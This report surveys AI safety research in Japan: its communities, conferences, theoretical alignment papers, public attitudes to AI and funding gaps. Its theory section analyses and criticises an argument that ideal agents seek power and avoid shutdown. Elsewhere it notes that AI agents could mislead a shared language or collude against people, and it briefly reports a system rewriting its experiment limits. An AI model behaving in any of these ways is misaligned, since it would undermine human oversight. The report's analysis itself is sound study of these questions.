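ALIGN came out of the conference. Its founding date is unclear. Takahashi's June 2024 slides give it as September 2024, but ALIGN had already helped with another conference in April, so the date is either a mistake or refers to a later formality. According to a LessWrong post by Shoka Kadoi, representatives of ALIGN, J-AISI and the AI Governance Association, an industry body, said they wanted to work together at a symposium celebrating ALIGN's establishment.

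Besides Yamakawa, ALIGN's directors include Ippei Fujisawa, a researcher at Araya, and Yusuke Hayashi, who used to work at the Bank of Japan and is now chief research officer of the company Humanity Brain. Dan Hendrycks of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety is an outside adviser. ALIGN had about 100 active members on Slack in June 2024. *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (Hayashi, 2025) reports more than 290 community members a year later, although that figure may include people who rarely take part.

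Most of ALIGN's activities are educational. It has run study groups on interpretability and AI governance, and it held a contest with the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence for scenarios about a future with superintelligence. It also holds webinars with foreign researchers. The event page for *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy*, a talk on a highly mathematical theory of agents, lists 61 attendees. Takahashi announced an introductory alignment course for July 2024 and called it the first in Japanese. Masayuki Nagai, a member of AI Safety Tokyo, had already been hosting an online study group in Japanese, so whether the course was the first depends on whether that group counts as one.

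In a 2024 talk to ALIGN, Ryan Kidd said that MATS, a large programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had no participants from Japan. Kidd recommended more courses in Japanese and an office where visiting researchers could work. Ryuichi Maruyama, ALIGN's acting chief operating officer, replied that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment, and that ALIGN existed partly to find more of them.

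In June 2024 Takahashi gave ALIGN 18 months to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan, an ambitious goal for a group of volunteers. The goal was partly met in research, as interpretability had its own session at the national AI conference in 2025, with an ALIGN researcher among the organisers. In policy, the government outlined binding rules almost a year after the deadline, apparently more because of fear of cyberattacks than because of ALIGN.

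ALIGN's most visible new activity in 2026 was Yamakawa's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which continues the work on post-singularity symbiosis. *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* (Yamakawa, 2026) lists Hayashi on the chapter's council, along with the Kyoto University researcher who proposed collective predictive coding, a theory Hayashi applies to alignment.

### AI Safety Tokyo

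Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who had worked on self-driving cars in Europe, founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. He had looked for others in Japan interested in working on AI safety and found none. AI Safety Tokyo reports on a funding page that it held 47 weekly seminars in its first year, which Rogers paid for himself. Each drew 4 to 13 people, and 52 different people attended in all.

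In a 2025 update, the group reported that about 100 people had taken part in at least two hours of discussion since early 2023. It also reported 13 regular members, meaning people who had been to two of the last three seminars, and an average attendance of seven people per seminar.

Average attendance was also seven in the first year, so new people kept coming but the seminar did not grow. The early seminars were weekly, but by 2025 they were monthly. At seven people each time, that reduced attendance from about 330 visits a year to 84.

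AI Safety Tokyo mostly attracts people in mid-career. Its members have included engineers at Google and Amazon, researchers at RIKEN and NII, and a technology lawyer. Its website lists seminars on research and policy topics, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, the AI Promotion Act and "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people might slowly lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover. The discussions are in English, and the website directs Japanese speakers to ALIGN.

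By Rogers's count, the first year led at least four academics and professionals to take up safety seriously. One was working closely with ALIGN, another was considering a move into safety research, a third was looking for a job at a large AI laboratory, and a fourth was starting an organisation to share good practice among AI companies. This is a good result for an evening seminar, though three of the four were still looking or planning.

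Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024. The group survived under Koskinen, a software engineer, and was still appealing for funds in 2026.

### From Tokyo to Oxford

AI Safety Tokyo's largest project was the Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS), which it organised with Noeon Research. Noeon is a Tokyo laboratory that aims to build general AI from explicit networks of knowledge, which people could inspect more easily than an ordinary neural network. Its chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, is a member of AI Safety Tokyo, and Rogers works for the company.

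| Conference | Place | Programme | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Alignment Conference, March 2023 | Tokyo | Two days of talks and group discussions | 65 people, 17 of them online |
| TAIS, April 2024 | Tokyo | Two days, with 18 talks and 7 posters | 105 people in person |
| TAIS, April 2025 | Tokyo | One afternoon, with two workshops | 120 seats |
| TAIS, May 2026 | Oxford | One day, with eight talks, two panels and posters | Up to 300 people in person |

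The 2024 conference had speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several non-profit groups. It was more useful to experienced researchers than the 2023 event; all the speakers who answered the organisers' survey said they had learned something new. About 45% of the attendees who responded had met a new research collaborator, although the survey was too soon after the event to show whether any research would follow.

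The organisers brought foreign safety research to Tokyo but reached few Japanese researchers. Only about a fifth of attendees were native Japanese speakers, though most lived in Japan. The organisers had advertised in Japanese and written to many Japanese universities, but couldn't afford simultaneous translation.

The next conference was smaller in scope. Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025) announces one workshop by Kanai on the global workspace and AI consciousness, and one by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, on the security of advanced AI. The page lists 169 attendees, which exceeds the number of seats and probably includes people who only registered.

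AI Safety Tokyo then looked for sponsors for a 2026 conference. The conference took place on 14 May in Oxford instead, which left Tokyo without its only regular event of this kind. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists Noeon and a governance research group at Oxford University as partners but doesn't mention AI Safety Tokyo. None of the eight invited speakers was from a Japanese institution. Rogers moderated a panel with Krutikov.

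### Would an ideal agent seek power?

In the June 2025 slides, Hayashi argued that Japan had little chance of building the most advanced AI, but that its researchers could contribute to alignment from outside. For example, Hayashi said that all the potential risks OpenAI cited when it invited outsiders to test its o3 model came from alignment research by outside organisations. Theory suits researchers in this position because it doesn't require large computers.

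Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter invented. AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate and chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ<sub>ν</sub> w(ν)·Q<sub>ν</sub>(a)

Here ν is a possible world, and w(ν) is the weight the agent gives it after everything the agent has seen so far. Simpler worlds start with more weight. Q<sub>ν</sub>(a) is the total reward the agent can expect in world ν if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible.

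Suppose only two worlds remain, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Going left earns 10 points in the first world and none in the second. Going right earns 4 in the first and 20 in the second. The expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for going left and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 for going right, so the agent goes right, even though left is better in the more likely world.

No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Hutter and others therefore proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It predicts its own future actions and learns from experience how good they are, so it doesn't have to search every possible future. Under certain assumptions, it does as well as AIXI once it has enough experience.

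Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow. A robot in a hall with four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, because its choice of door determines where it ends up. If all four doors led to the same corridor, its choice would make no difference and its empowerment would be zero.

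The paper's argument has five main steps:

1. Exact empowerment is usually too hard to calculate, so researchers estimate it by having a program guess which actions led to each outcome. The worse the guesses, the lower the estimate. This estimate is "variational" empowerment.
2. Hayashi and Takahashi identify perfect guesses with the optimal policy, π\*, and the program's guesses with the agent's present policy, ζ. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) For a single action, this gives: variational empowerment = true empowerment − D(π\*‖ζ). D measures how far the present policy is from the optimal one, and is zero when they match.
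3. They give Self-AIXI a penalty of λ·D(π\*‖ζ) for differing from the optimal policy, where λ sets the size of the penalty.
4. As the agent learns, its policy approaches AIXI's and D falls to zero.
5. Variational empowerment therefore reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment, and that an agent which does so will tend to seek power.

Older arguments about power-seeking treat power as a means to an end. An agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it achieve the goal. Hayashi and Takahashi add that an agent could also want power simply to keep its options open. If two places offered the same short-term reward, it would prefer the one where it had more control. If so, an AI scientist that wanted only to discover the truth might also be dangerous.

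The last step doesn't follow. In the hall where every door leads to the same corridor, the robot's true empowerment is zero. If its policy is already optimal, D is also zero, so its variational empowerment is zero (0 − 0 = 0). That is the maximum for this hall, but the robot still has no control over where it goes, and the formula gives it no reason to look for a better place. Reducing D makes the estimate of empowerment more accurate without increasing the true amount. To seek power, the agent would have to choose actions because they led to states with higher true empowerment.

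The second step is also open to objection because it equates a guess about past actions with a rule for choosing future ones, without enough justification. Someone who finds the robot in the kitchen can work out which door it used, but the robot had to choose a door before it got there. The third step adds a penalty that isn't part of the original Self-AIXI, and Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that setting λ to zero gives the original agent. The title's claim about "universal AI" is therefore too broad.

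The warning is more convincing for agents whose developers explicitly reward empowerment, as some do to encourage exploration. A robot with that reward would try to leave the corridor. The paper has no experiments with such agents, and its theory assumes unlimited computing power and memory. The older argument that power is useful for almost any goal is unaffected, so none of this shows that advanced AI is safe.

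Hayashi has since drawn a bolder conclusion, named in the title of the talk *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ* (2025), or "the artificial general intelligence (AGI) development dilemma". In the June slides, Hayashi argues that an agent can't reach AIXI's level without maximising empowerment, so developers of general AI must make it more autonomous, but more autonomous agents tend to stop following their users' instructions. This argument has the same gap as the paper. It also assumes that useful general AI has to approach AIXI, although an AI system could be good enough for nearly all work and still be far from a perfect agent.

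### Agreement through shared words

Hayashi presents collective predictive coding as a new direction for alignment. The theory comes from Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University. Predictive coding is the idea that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and learns from its errors. Taniguchi extends this idea to groups, which develop words that help all their members predict the world. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people who see an apple from different angles. Each has a different picture of it, and the word "apple" connects them.

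Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, explain how a group could reach such a word without a leader. Two agents play a "naming game":

1. Both look at the same object, and each forms its own impression of it.
2. The speaker proposes a word that fits its impression.
3. The listener compares the new word with its present one. It always accepts a word that fits its own impression better, and sometimes accepts one that fits worse.
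4. They swap roles and repeat.

In the standard version, the listener accepts the new word with probability

min(1, P(z|new word) / P(z|old word))

where z is the listener's impression. Suppose the listener now calls the object a "tomato", and the probability of its impression given that word is 0.2. If the probability given "apple" is 0.6, the ratio is 3 and it accepts "apple" at once. If the probability given "plum" is 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 and it accepts "plum" one time in four. Over many rounds, the words come to reflect what both agents have seen, although neither has access to the other's observations. Mathematically, the two agents together carry out Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating beliefs on evidence.

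Taniguchi and colleagues apply the same idea to science. A scientist makes observations, forms a hypothesis and writes a paper, which plays the role of the word. Reviewers then accept or reject the paper based on their own knowledge. Hayashi is one of the five co-authors, and another works at Araya. The group thanks ALIGN for bringing them together. *Royal Society Open Science* later published the work.

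Naming games are attractive for alignment because the person and the AI each change what the other believes, whereas ordinary training adjusts a model to people's judgements. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people played such a game with an AI agent. A household robot could use something similar to learn what its owner means by "tidy", and the owner could learn what the robot can see.

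ALIGN has also used the theory to ask whether a society of humans, AI and superintelligence could be stable. Takahashi's 2024 slides describe a project to analyse the society's "free energy", which roughly measures how badly its members predict what they observe. A stable state would be one the society tends to return to after a disturbance. Inoue's 2026 conference paper, *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel*, looks for conditions under which superintelligent agents could communicate almost perfectly, and asks whether ethical norms might emerge from this.

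The main difficulty is that agents can agree about the world and still want different things, as a burglar and a homeowner can agree about where the safe is. Low free energy would show that people and AI systems predicted their world well, but a society in which people had lost all influence might be very predictable. Better communication among superintelligent agents could also help them work together against people.

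The naming game also assumes that the players follow its rules. An AI system that rejected good words or proposed misleading ones could push the shared language in its own favour. Because the shared word combines everyone's observations, a thousand AI agents could also easily outweigh one person. The theory could help engineers build AI that understands people better, but it would need some account of goals, honesty and fair influence before it could solve much of the alignment problem.

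### Contacts, but few careers

By 2026 Tokyo was somewhere between the organisers' two worlds. The community had lasted more than three years, and people it brought together had gone on to write papers. Members of AI Safety Tokyo had met officials at several J-AISI events. Researchers with ties to ALIGN had done careful experimental work on interpretability, which is probably more useful to safety engineers now than the theories of empowerment and shared words.

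But the community still depended on a few people's free time. In the 2025 update, AI Safety Tokyo said it lacked people with time and energy even more than it lacked money, and could run training camps and manage research if it could pay one person full-time. ALIGN's slides from that June list one staff member, the acting chief operating officer. The seminar continued after Rogers left, but a year and a half later the conference moved to Britain, where its founder had gone.

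The other problem was that many of AI Safety Tokyo's regular members wanted to work in safety but couldn't find suitable jobs in Japan. They were mostly mid-career and less willing than students to give up a secure job, so the group asked for professors who would supervise doctoral students on safety topics and companies that would hire its members.

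## Do Japanese attitudes to robots and AI explain the small interest in catastrophic risk?

Japanese attitudes to robots and AI probably don't explain why so few researchers in Japan work on catastrophic risk. Surveys don't show that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots or unafraid of AI, and even if they were, that wouldn't explain the small number of researchers. Culture may have more influence on what those researchers choose to study than on how many there are.

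### The case for a cultural explanation

The explanation is roughly that Japanese people grow up with religions that find spirits in ordinary things and with stories in which robots are friends. The idea of a machine turning on its makers would therefore seem less natural to them than to people raised on *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, and fewer of them would think of studying it.

In *日本人とロボット*, a critical history of this idea, Kureha (2021) traces it to a 1973 speech in Kyoto by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao. Umesao said that the gods, who used to live in plants and animals, had moved into buildings, machines and tools. He cited the customs of hanging New Year decorations on cars and putting rice cakes in front of the telephone. Takuji Okuno, who stresses Buddhism, later called this attitude "techno-animism" and wrote that people who had lost touch with nature "came to see souls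 in machines". In *‘Rinri’*, Kitano (2006) argues that animism and traditional Japanese ethics have helped the country's robotics.

Some roboticists agree. Minoru Asada writes that Japanese people feel a soul in everything, even desks and cups, and so readily accept the idea of a robot with a heart. Shuro Nakajima makes a stronger claim that bears directly on superintelligence. Nakajima thinks Japanese people feel no unease "even if beings superior to humans are everywhere", because they are used to having gods in every mountain and river.

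In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, Ito (2018) writes that "compared to the Japanese, the Western world is warier of robots." He attributes the difference to religion and to the West's history of slavery on an industrial scale. A society that once kept slaves might more easily imagine its servants rebelling. Fiction matters too. Ito grew up watching anime in which people merge with machines, and he notes that the city of Niiza registered the robot hero Astro Boy as a resident.

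Some people interested in alignment also support this explanation. Kadoi writes on LessWrong that Japanese discussions show an expectation that people can form a bond with AI, and that an "animistic and polytheistic cultural background" led to the question of how humanity and general AI could prosper together.

The attachment to robots that these writers describe is real. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave a family register to Paro, a robot seal, and owners have held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. But the explanation combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that Japanese people like robots, that they don't fear AI, and that this is why Japan does little research on catastrophic risk.

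### Do Japanese people like robots more than others do?

Kureha separates believing that a thing has a soul from feeling friendly towards it. There is some evidence that the belief is more common in Japan. In one survey, Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish students to say that living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In another, they were more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object.

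However, an object believed to have a soul can still be seen as dangerous. In old Japanese tales, tools acquire souls after many years of use, and some of them then curse people. A person who really thought that an AI system had a mind of its own would have more reason to wonder what it wanted.

Researchers have tested friendliness towards robots many times. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, asked 467 people in seven countries how far they agreed with 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". About half came from universities and the rest from online groups for Aibo fans. The table gives the average scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes.

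| Country | People (from Aibo groups) | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 (37) | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 (29) | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 (81) | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 (13) | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 (41) | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 (24) | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
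| Mexico | 21 (5) | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests. The results support this, since the Japanese respondents didn't differ significantly from the Americans on any of the three scales and had the most negative average on emotions. But they were significantly less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. Part of that gap may come from the sample, because Aibo fans, who liked robots more, made up 60% of the Japanese group and 38% of the German one.

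A smaller study by some of the same researchers is often cited as evidence that the Japanese are more worried about robots than others are. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) compared 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, and found the Japanese significantly more concerned about the effect of robots on society. The 2007 paper repeats this in its conclusions, but its scores hardly support it, because four of the other six countries had a more negative average on this concern.

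Kureha reviews several later comparisons. Korean and American students had both good and bad images of robots, while Japanese students had no strong image of either kind. Japanese and European students were similarly positive about robots. Japanese university staff gave more favourable answers than American staff on a questionnaire, but the two groups didn't differ on a test of how quickly people link robots with pleasant or unpleasant ideas. The researchers suggested that some participants may have wanted to seem fonder of robots than they were.

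The results for human-like robots are mixed. In two studies, Japanese participants liked them more than Europeans did, but in a third, Americans felt more at ease with them than Japanese participants did. *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), a thesis comparing Japan with Austria, didn't confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country either.

Most of these samples were small or consisted of students and academics, so a modest national difference could have gone undetected, but the results make a large one unlikely.

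Japan's reputation for loving robots may come more from industry than from religion. According to Sabanovic (2014), Japan became known as the "Robot Kingdom" in the 1980s, when it led the world in factory robots. Workers accepted the machines, and some gave them names. But Kureha mentions that they may also have been calm because many had jobs for life and didn't expect to lose their wages to a robot. Government, industry and universities have also promoted the image of a robot-loving nation, partly to increase demand for robots.

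### Are Japanese people less afraid of AI?

Fondness for a robot dog in 2005 is weak evidence of how people feel about a system that can write code or run a company's accounts. The best recent comparison of attitudes to AI across countries is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey. Pew asked nationally representative samples of adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

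| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% | 55% |

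The Japanese were clearly less worried than the Americans, which fits the cultural explanation. But their answers were almost identical to those of the Germans, who have no Shinto tradition. If old traditions kept people calm, older people should be less worried than younger people, but 38% of Japanese adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, against 14% of those under 35. Older people were also more worried in most of the other countries, so the age gap probably has little to do with Japan. Ignorance can't explain the moderate level of concern either, since 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in the survey.

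A 2026 survey by the research company Ipsos also found mild feelings about AI in Japan. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) reports that 47% of Japanese respondents were excited about products and services that use AI, and 31% were nervous. By comparison, 74% were excited in South Korea and 83% in China, while 67% were nervous in Australia (Ipsos, 2026). Japanese respondents may be more likely than others to choose moderate answers, which would make both their hopes and their fears look weaker than they are.

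The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) calls Japanese opinion of AI "strikingly pessimistic", based on a 2024 Ipsos survey, and attributes this to a weak economy, low trust in institutions and little experience of using AI. The pessimism is partly a lack of hope that AI will improve jobs or the economy, which people can feel without fearing AI.

The Cabinet Office gives many citizens' anxiety about AI as one of its two reasons for the AI Promotion Act. Pew also found that 83% of Japanese adults were at least as concerned about AI as they were excited. But the survey question doesn't distinguish fear of losing one's job from fear of losing control of AI, and the documented worries are mostly everyday ones. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists privacy, unreliable answers, copyright and harm to students' thinking. In *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), the foreword to a white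 paper, Japan's Minister of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions bias, false answers, electricity use, security, jobs and dependence on AI, and neither list includes a catastrophe.

Fear doesn't seem to have kept many people in Japan from using AI. In March 2026, Cabinet Office slides still put the share of people using generative AI at 27% in Japan, against 81% in China, 70% in the United States and 60% in Germany. When non-users gave their reasons, 40.4% said they didn't need it, 38.6% said they didn't know how to use it, and only 3.7% mentioned leaks, security or safety.

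Those figures, from 2024, are now out of date. In the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 58.8% of respondents had used generative AI, up from 26.7% a year earlier. The new figure comes from an online survey of 1,236 people in January and February 2026, which included teenagers, unlike the earlier survey. Without teenagers it is 52.2%, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026), so use still roughly doubled. Japan remains behind the other three countries, but low use is becoming a poor explanation for Japanese opinion.

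In an April 2023 Kyodo poll cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, almost 70% of respondents wanted stricter regulation of AI development. The poll was taken soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure may have changed. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* also reports majorities for regulation in almost every country it covered, so this view isn't peculiar to Japan. Still, a public that was relaxed about AI would probably not have answered this way. Japanese people also have limited trust in potential regulators. In the Pew survey, about as many trusted the European Union (43%) and the United States (41%) to regulate AI as trusted their own country.

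### From public opinion to research

Even if the surveys had found that most Japanese people felt no fear of AI, as the cultural explanation predicts, that wouldn't mean hardly anyone would study catastrophic risk. A research field needs only a few people, and they don't have to be typical. To use invented numbers, if a country had 10,000 AI researchers and 2% of them wanted to work on the subject, that would be 200 people, and there would still be 100 if culture halved the share. Members of AI Safety Tokyo have also looked for safety jobs in Japan without finding any, so a lack of interest can't be the only obstacle.

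Public concern is also a poor guide to what a country does about severe risks. Italians and Greeks are about as worried about AI as Americans, but neither country is known for research on catastrophic risk. South Koreans were the least worried of all 25 nations, yet Naver and Samsung signed the 2024 Seoul commitments on dangerous models and no Japanese company did. Japan's own government moved from voluntary measures to a plan for binding duties over a few months in 2026, when AI became much better at cyberattacks, and the country's traditions can't have changed in that time.

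The best defence of the cultural explanation is that the attitudes of professors, research managers and officials matter far more than those of the general public. A young researcher may avoid catastrophic risk if senior colleagues think it belongs in science fiction. But the surveys above polled the public, students or university staff in general, not AI researchers, so they can't show how common such attitudes are or whether they come from Japanese culture.

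A better test would be to ask AI researchers in Japan and several other countries how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether more people should work on preventing one, and whether they would take a paid post to do so. If Japanese researchers gave lower estimates and said they would turn down the post, that would strongly support the cultural explanation. If they gave similar answers but had no such posts available to them, the reasons for the small interest would be institutional.

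### Where culture may matter

Culture could still affect which questions researchers ask. The ethics code of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence requires AI to follow the same rules as the organization's members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". In Carnegie Council's *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, Ema says this requirement came mainly from researchers' wish to create human-like AI. She adds that many people still lack sufficient rights, which is a reason to think carefully before admitting machines.

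Work on coexistence, such as Yamakawa's post-singularity symbiosis, has a similar emphasis, even though Yamakawa expects people to lose control of superintelligence. Kadoi, too, connects cooperation between Japanese safety groups with humanity's survival. A friendly view of machines seems to affect the remedies they propose more than their view of the danger. Even this influence is hard to prove, since researchers elsewhere have proposed that humans and AI develop their values together, and Yamakawa gives reasons for his position that don't depend on being Japanese.

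An emphasis on companionship has its own risks. Kureha warns that people who praise techno-animism may overlook how companies can exploit an owner's attachment to a robot, for example by claiming that it needs expensive care. Kureha doubts that most owners are deceived, since many treat a robot as alive while knowing that it isn't, as in a game of make-believe. But children and people with dementia may not know this, and a language model that can hold a conversation is much more persuasive than a robot seal.

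## Which institutional reasons kept catastrophic-risk research small?

Research on catastrophic risk stayed small in Japan mainly because there were almost no paid jobs in it. The government and industry funded quality checks and wider use of AI, and few private donors filled the gap. The lack of a frontier laboratory and the dominance of English probably mattered less. This ranking is tentative because it depends partly on comparing Japan with three countries that differ from it in many ways.

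### How small is it?

There seems to be no official count of people or papers, so any figure depends on what one includes. The widest measure, Emerging Technology Observatory's statistics page *AI safety*, counts 931 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Japanese organisation. Japan ranks tenth in the world, with about 2% of the total. Britain has 2,471 articles, nearly five times as many per person, and the United States has 11,829. Safety is a small field worldwide, making up about 2% of all AI research according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*.

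Most of the 931 articles probably have little to do with catastrophic risk. The ten companies with the most articles include the car-parts maker Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests that the category covers a lot of product safety.

By a narrower count, Japan has produced about ten papers since 2018 whose main subject is AI that seeks power, escapes human control or surpasses people. Yamakawa wrote or co-wrote most of them. This count leaves out the Darwin Gödel Machine, because most of its team worked in Canada, and J-AISI's tests of attack code, which concern misuse. It probably also misses some work in Japanese and papers that discuss the subject only in passing.

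Paid positions are the hardest to count, because job titles seldom mention catastrophic risk. One example comes from *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a post by a research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance start-up. The start-up has a contract with J-AISI and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for testing frontier models. The table lists the positions that public sources mention.

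| Employer | Paid work related to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| J-AISI | Some of its staff test models for cyberattack skills, but the number is unpublished |
| Tokyo governance start-up | At least one engineer, on the test environment |
| Araya | At least one full-time alignment researcher, hired in 2023 |
| ALIGN | One staff member in June 2025, who ran its operations |
| University of Tokyo | Yamakawa's research post |
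| Sakana AI | A security research group that began hiring in November 2026 |

A reasonable guess is that 10 to 30 people in Japan research catastrophic AI risk, most of them working on misuse and only a handful on alignment or loss of control. Even 30 would be less than 3% of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time at AI safety organisations worldwide in 2025. The guess could be too low if, for example, robotics professors are supervising students on deceptive AI without publicising it. The two dedicated alignment groups, ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo, have few paid posts because they depend largely on volunteers.

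### Somebody else's problem

A researcher in Tokyo reads about AI models misbehaving in somebody else's report, while engineers at a frontier laboratory see it happen in their own models, can examine those models from the inside, and work for a company with an obvious reason to fix them. In his 2025 slides, Hayashi argues that only companies and governments trying to build general AI take alignment seriously, and that they are all in San Francisco or between Beijing and Shanghai. He says Japan isn't even competing, so it concentrates on domestic governance and on getting information from the United States.

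Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* credits the United States with 50 landmark models in 2025, China with 31, South Korea with five, and Canada, France and Britain with one each. Japan isn't among the countries it lists.

But Singapore isn't listed either, and it has become a centre of safety research. On the next slide, Hayashi also predicts that people who can't build general AI will move into newer fields such as safety, and gives the example of a British state programme on AI safeguards with a budget of about ¥11 billion. Being outside the race could therefore be a reason to specialise in safety.

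Sakana AI's history is another reason for doubt. In 2024 its system began rewriting the limits on its experiments, so at least one Japanese company had a local example of the problem. The company did not announce a research group whose work includes AI safety until two years later.

### Plenty of money, but few funders

Private investors put $0.93 billion into AI in Japan in 2024 and $109.08 billion in the United States, according to slides from the Cabinet Office. The gap has probably widened since, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion. Investment could help safety research because rich AI companies can afford safety teams, and their founders and early employees may later become donors.

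The Cabinet Office's claim that Japan's government spends less than a thirtieth as much on AI as the US government is unreliable. The claim is based on spending from 2019 to 2023 of $10 billion for Japan and $329 billion for the United States, but the American figure probably includes private investment. Stanford HAI puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

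Total investment is a weak explanation because this research is cheap. If 20 researchers cost ¥15 million each per year, including overheads, the total would be ¥300 million, or about 3% of J-AISI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. In December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi said the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures for the time being, and ¥300 million is 0.03% of ¥1 trillion.

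Japan could therefore have paid for a small field, but small groups like Koskinen's found almost no grants they could win. Foreign donors helped occasionally, as with the 2023 conference. AI Safety Tokyo's 2025 update mentions that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had named the group on its website as an example of work it would like to fund. Open Philanthropy had never given the group a grant.

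The engineer disagrees with Koskinen about money, as the title of the post makes clear. AI Safety Tokyo's position is between theirs, because it lacked people's time more than money, but money can buy time. A volunteer who would have to give up a salary to organise a training camp is short of both time and money.

### Careers that end after a year

Koskinen has talked to about a third of Tokyo's AI safety community and describes trained people leaving the field for lack of funding. Some had completed MATS, the mentoring programme, or ARENA, a technical course in AI safety. Koskinen expects that two to four times as many people have left as were identified in these conversations.

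Most regular members of AI Safety Tokyo are closer in position to a 40-year-old engineer than to a student, who can spend a year on alignment and quit with little loss. The engineer gives up a salary and seniority for a grant that may end after a year, and then has to change fields again or emigrate if no other employer in Tokyo wants the same skills.

The group's appeal for supervisors and employers shows how few options its members had. It hoped Japanese firms would hire them to help with complying with AI rules, which is useful work but would have taken them away from the subject they wanted to study. The shortage of supervisors would take longer to fix, because if few professors publish on catastrophic risk, they will train few students, and few of the next professors will be able to supervise it.

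The Japan AI Safety Institute has struggled to fill its posts, so a shortage of jobs doesn't fully explain why the field stayed small. But many of its new posts are filled by staff on loan from other ministries, which doesn't help an engineer who wants to change career. The supply of trained people is also growing. The ARENA course in Tokyo has more than 20 students, and if most of them want to stay in safety, they could outnumber the suitable openings in a single year.

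The lack of careers in the field can't be the original cause either, because every country started without them. It explains why the field stayed small after a few people became interested, but not why somebody paid for the first posts elsewhere and nobody did in Japan.

### Whom do foreign AI companies hire in Tokyo?

Foreign companies could have created those first posts. Anthropic chose Tokyo for its first Asia-Pacific office in October 2025. In *Opening our Tokyo office*, its chief executive calls Japan "a vital hub for growing our business", and the company's recruitment fits that description. *Join our team* lists 15 posts in Tokyo, most in sales, customer support and finance, and none in safety research. The company's alignment science posts are in San Francisco and London, and its AI safety fellowship is open to people in Britain, Canada and the United States.

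OpenAI has the same pattern on a larger scale. Of the 839 openings on its careers page, 31 are specifically in Tokyo, and they involve selling its products, marketing them or helping customers use them. All the openings on its alignment team are in San Francisco. These lists only show openings at one time, and some of OpenAI's are available in several places that the page doesn't name, but if there were a safety research team in Tokyo, the lists would probably include some sign of it.

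Two job advertisements are partial exceptions. Anthropic's *External Affairs, Japan* seeks a policy expert in Tokyo to work on AI safety and support the company's commercial expansion. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist* describes a research group in Tokyo that works on models combining text with other kinds of data, especially for voice conversation. Google DeepMind evidently thinks good research is possible in Tokyo, so it has no safety teams there because it chose to put them elsewhere.

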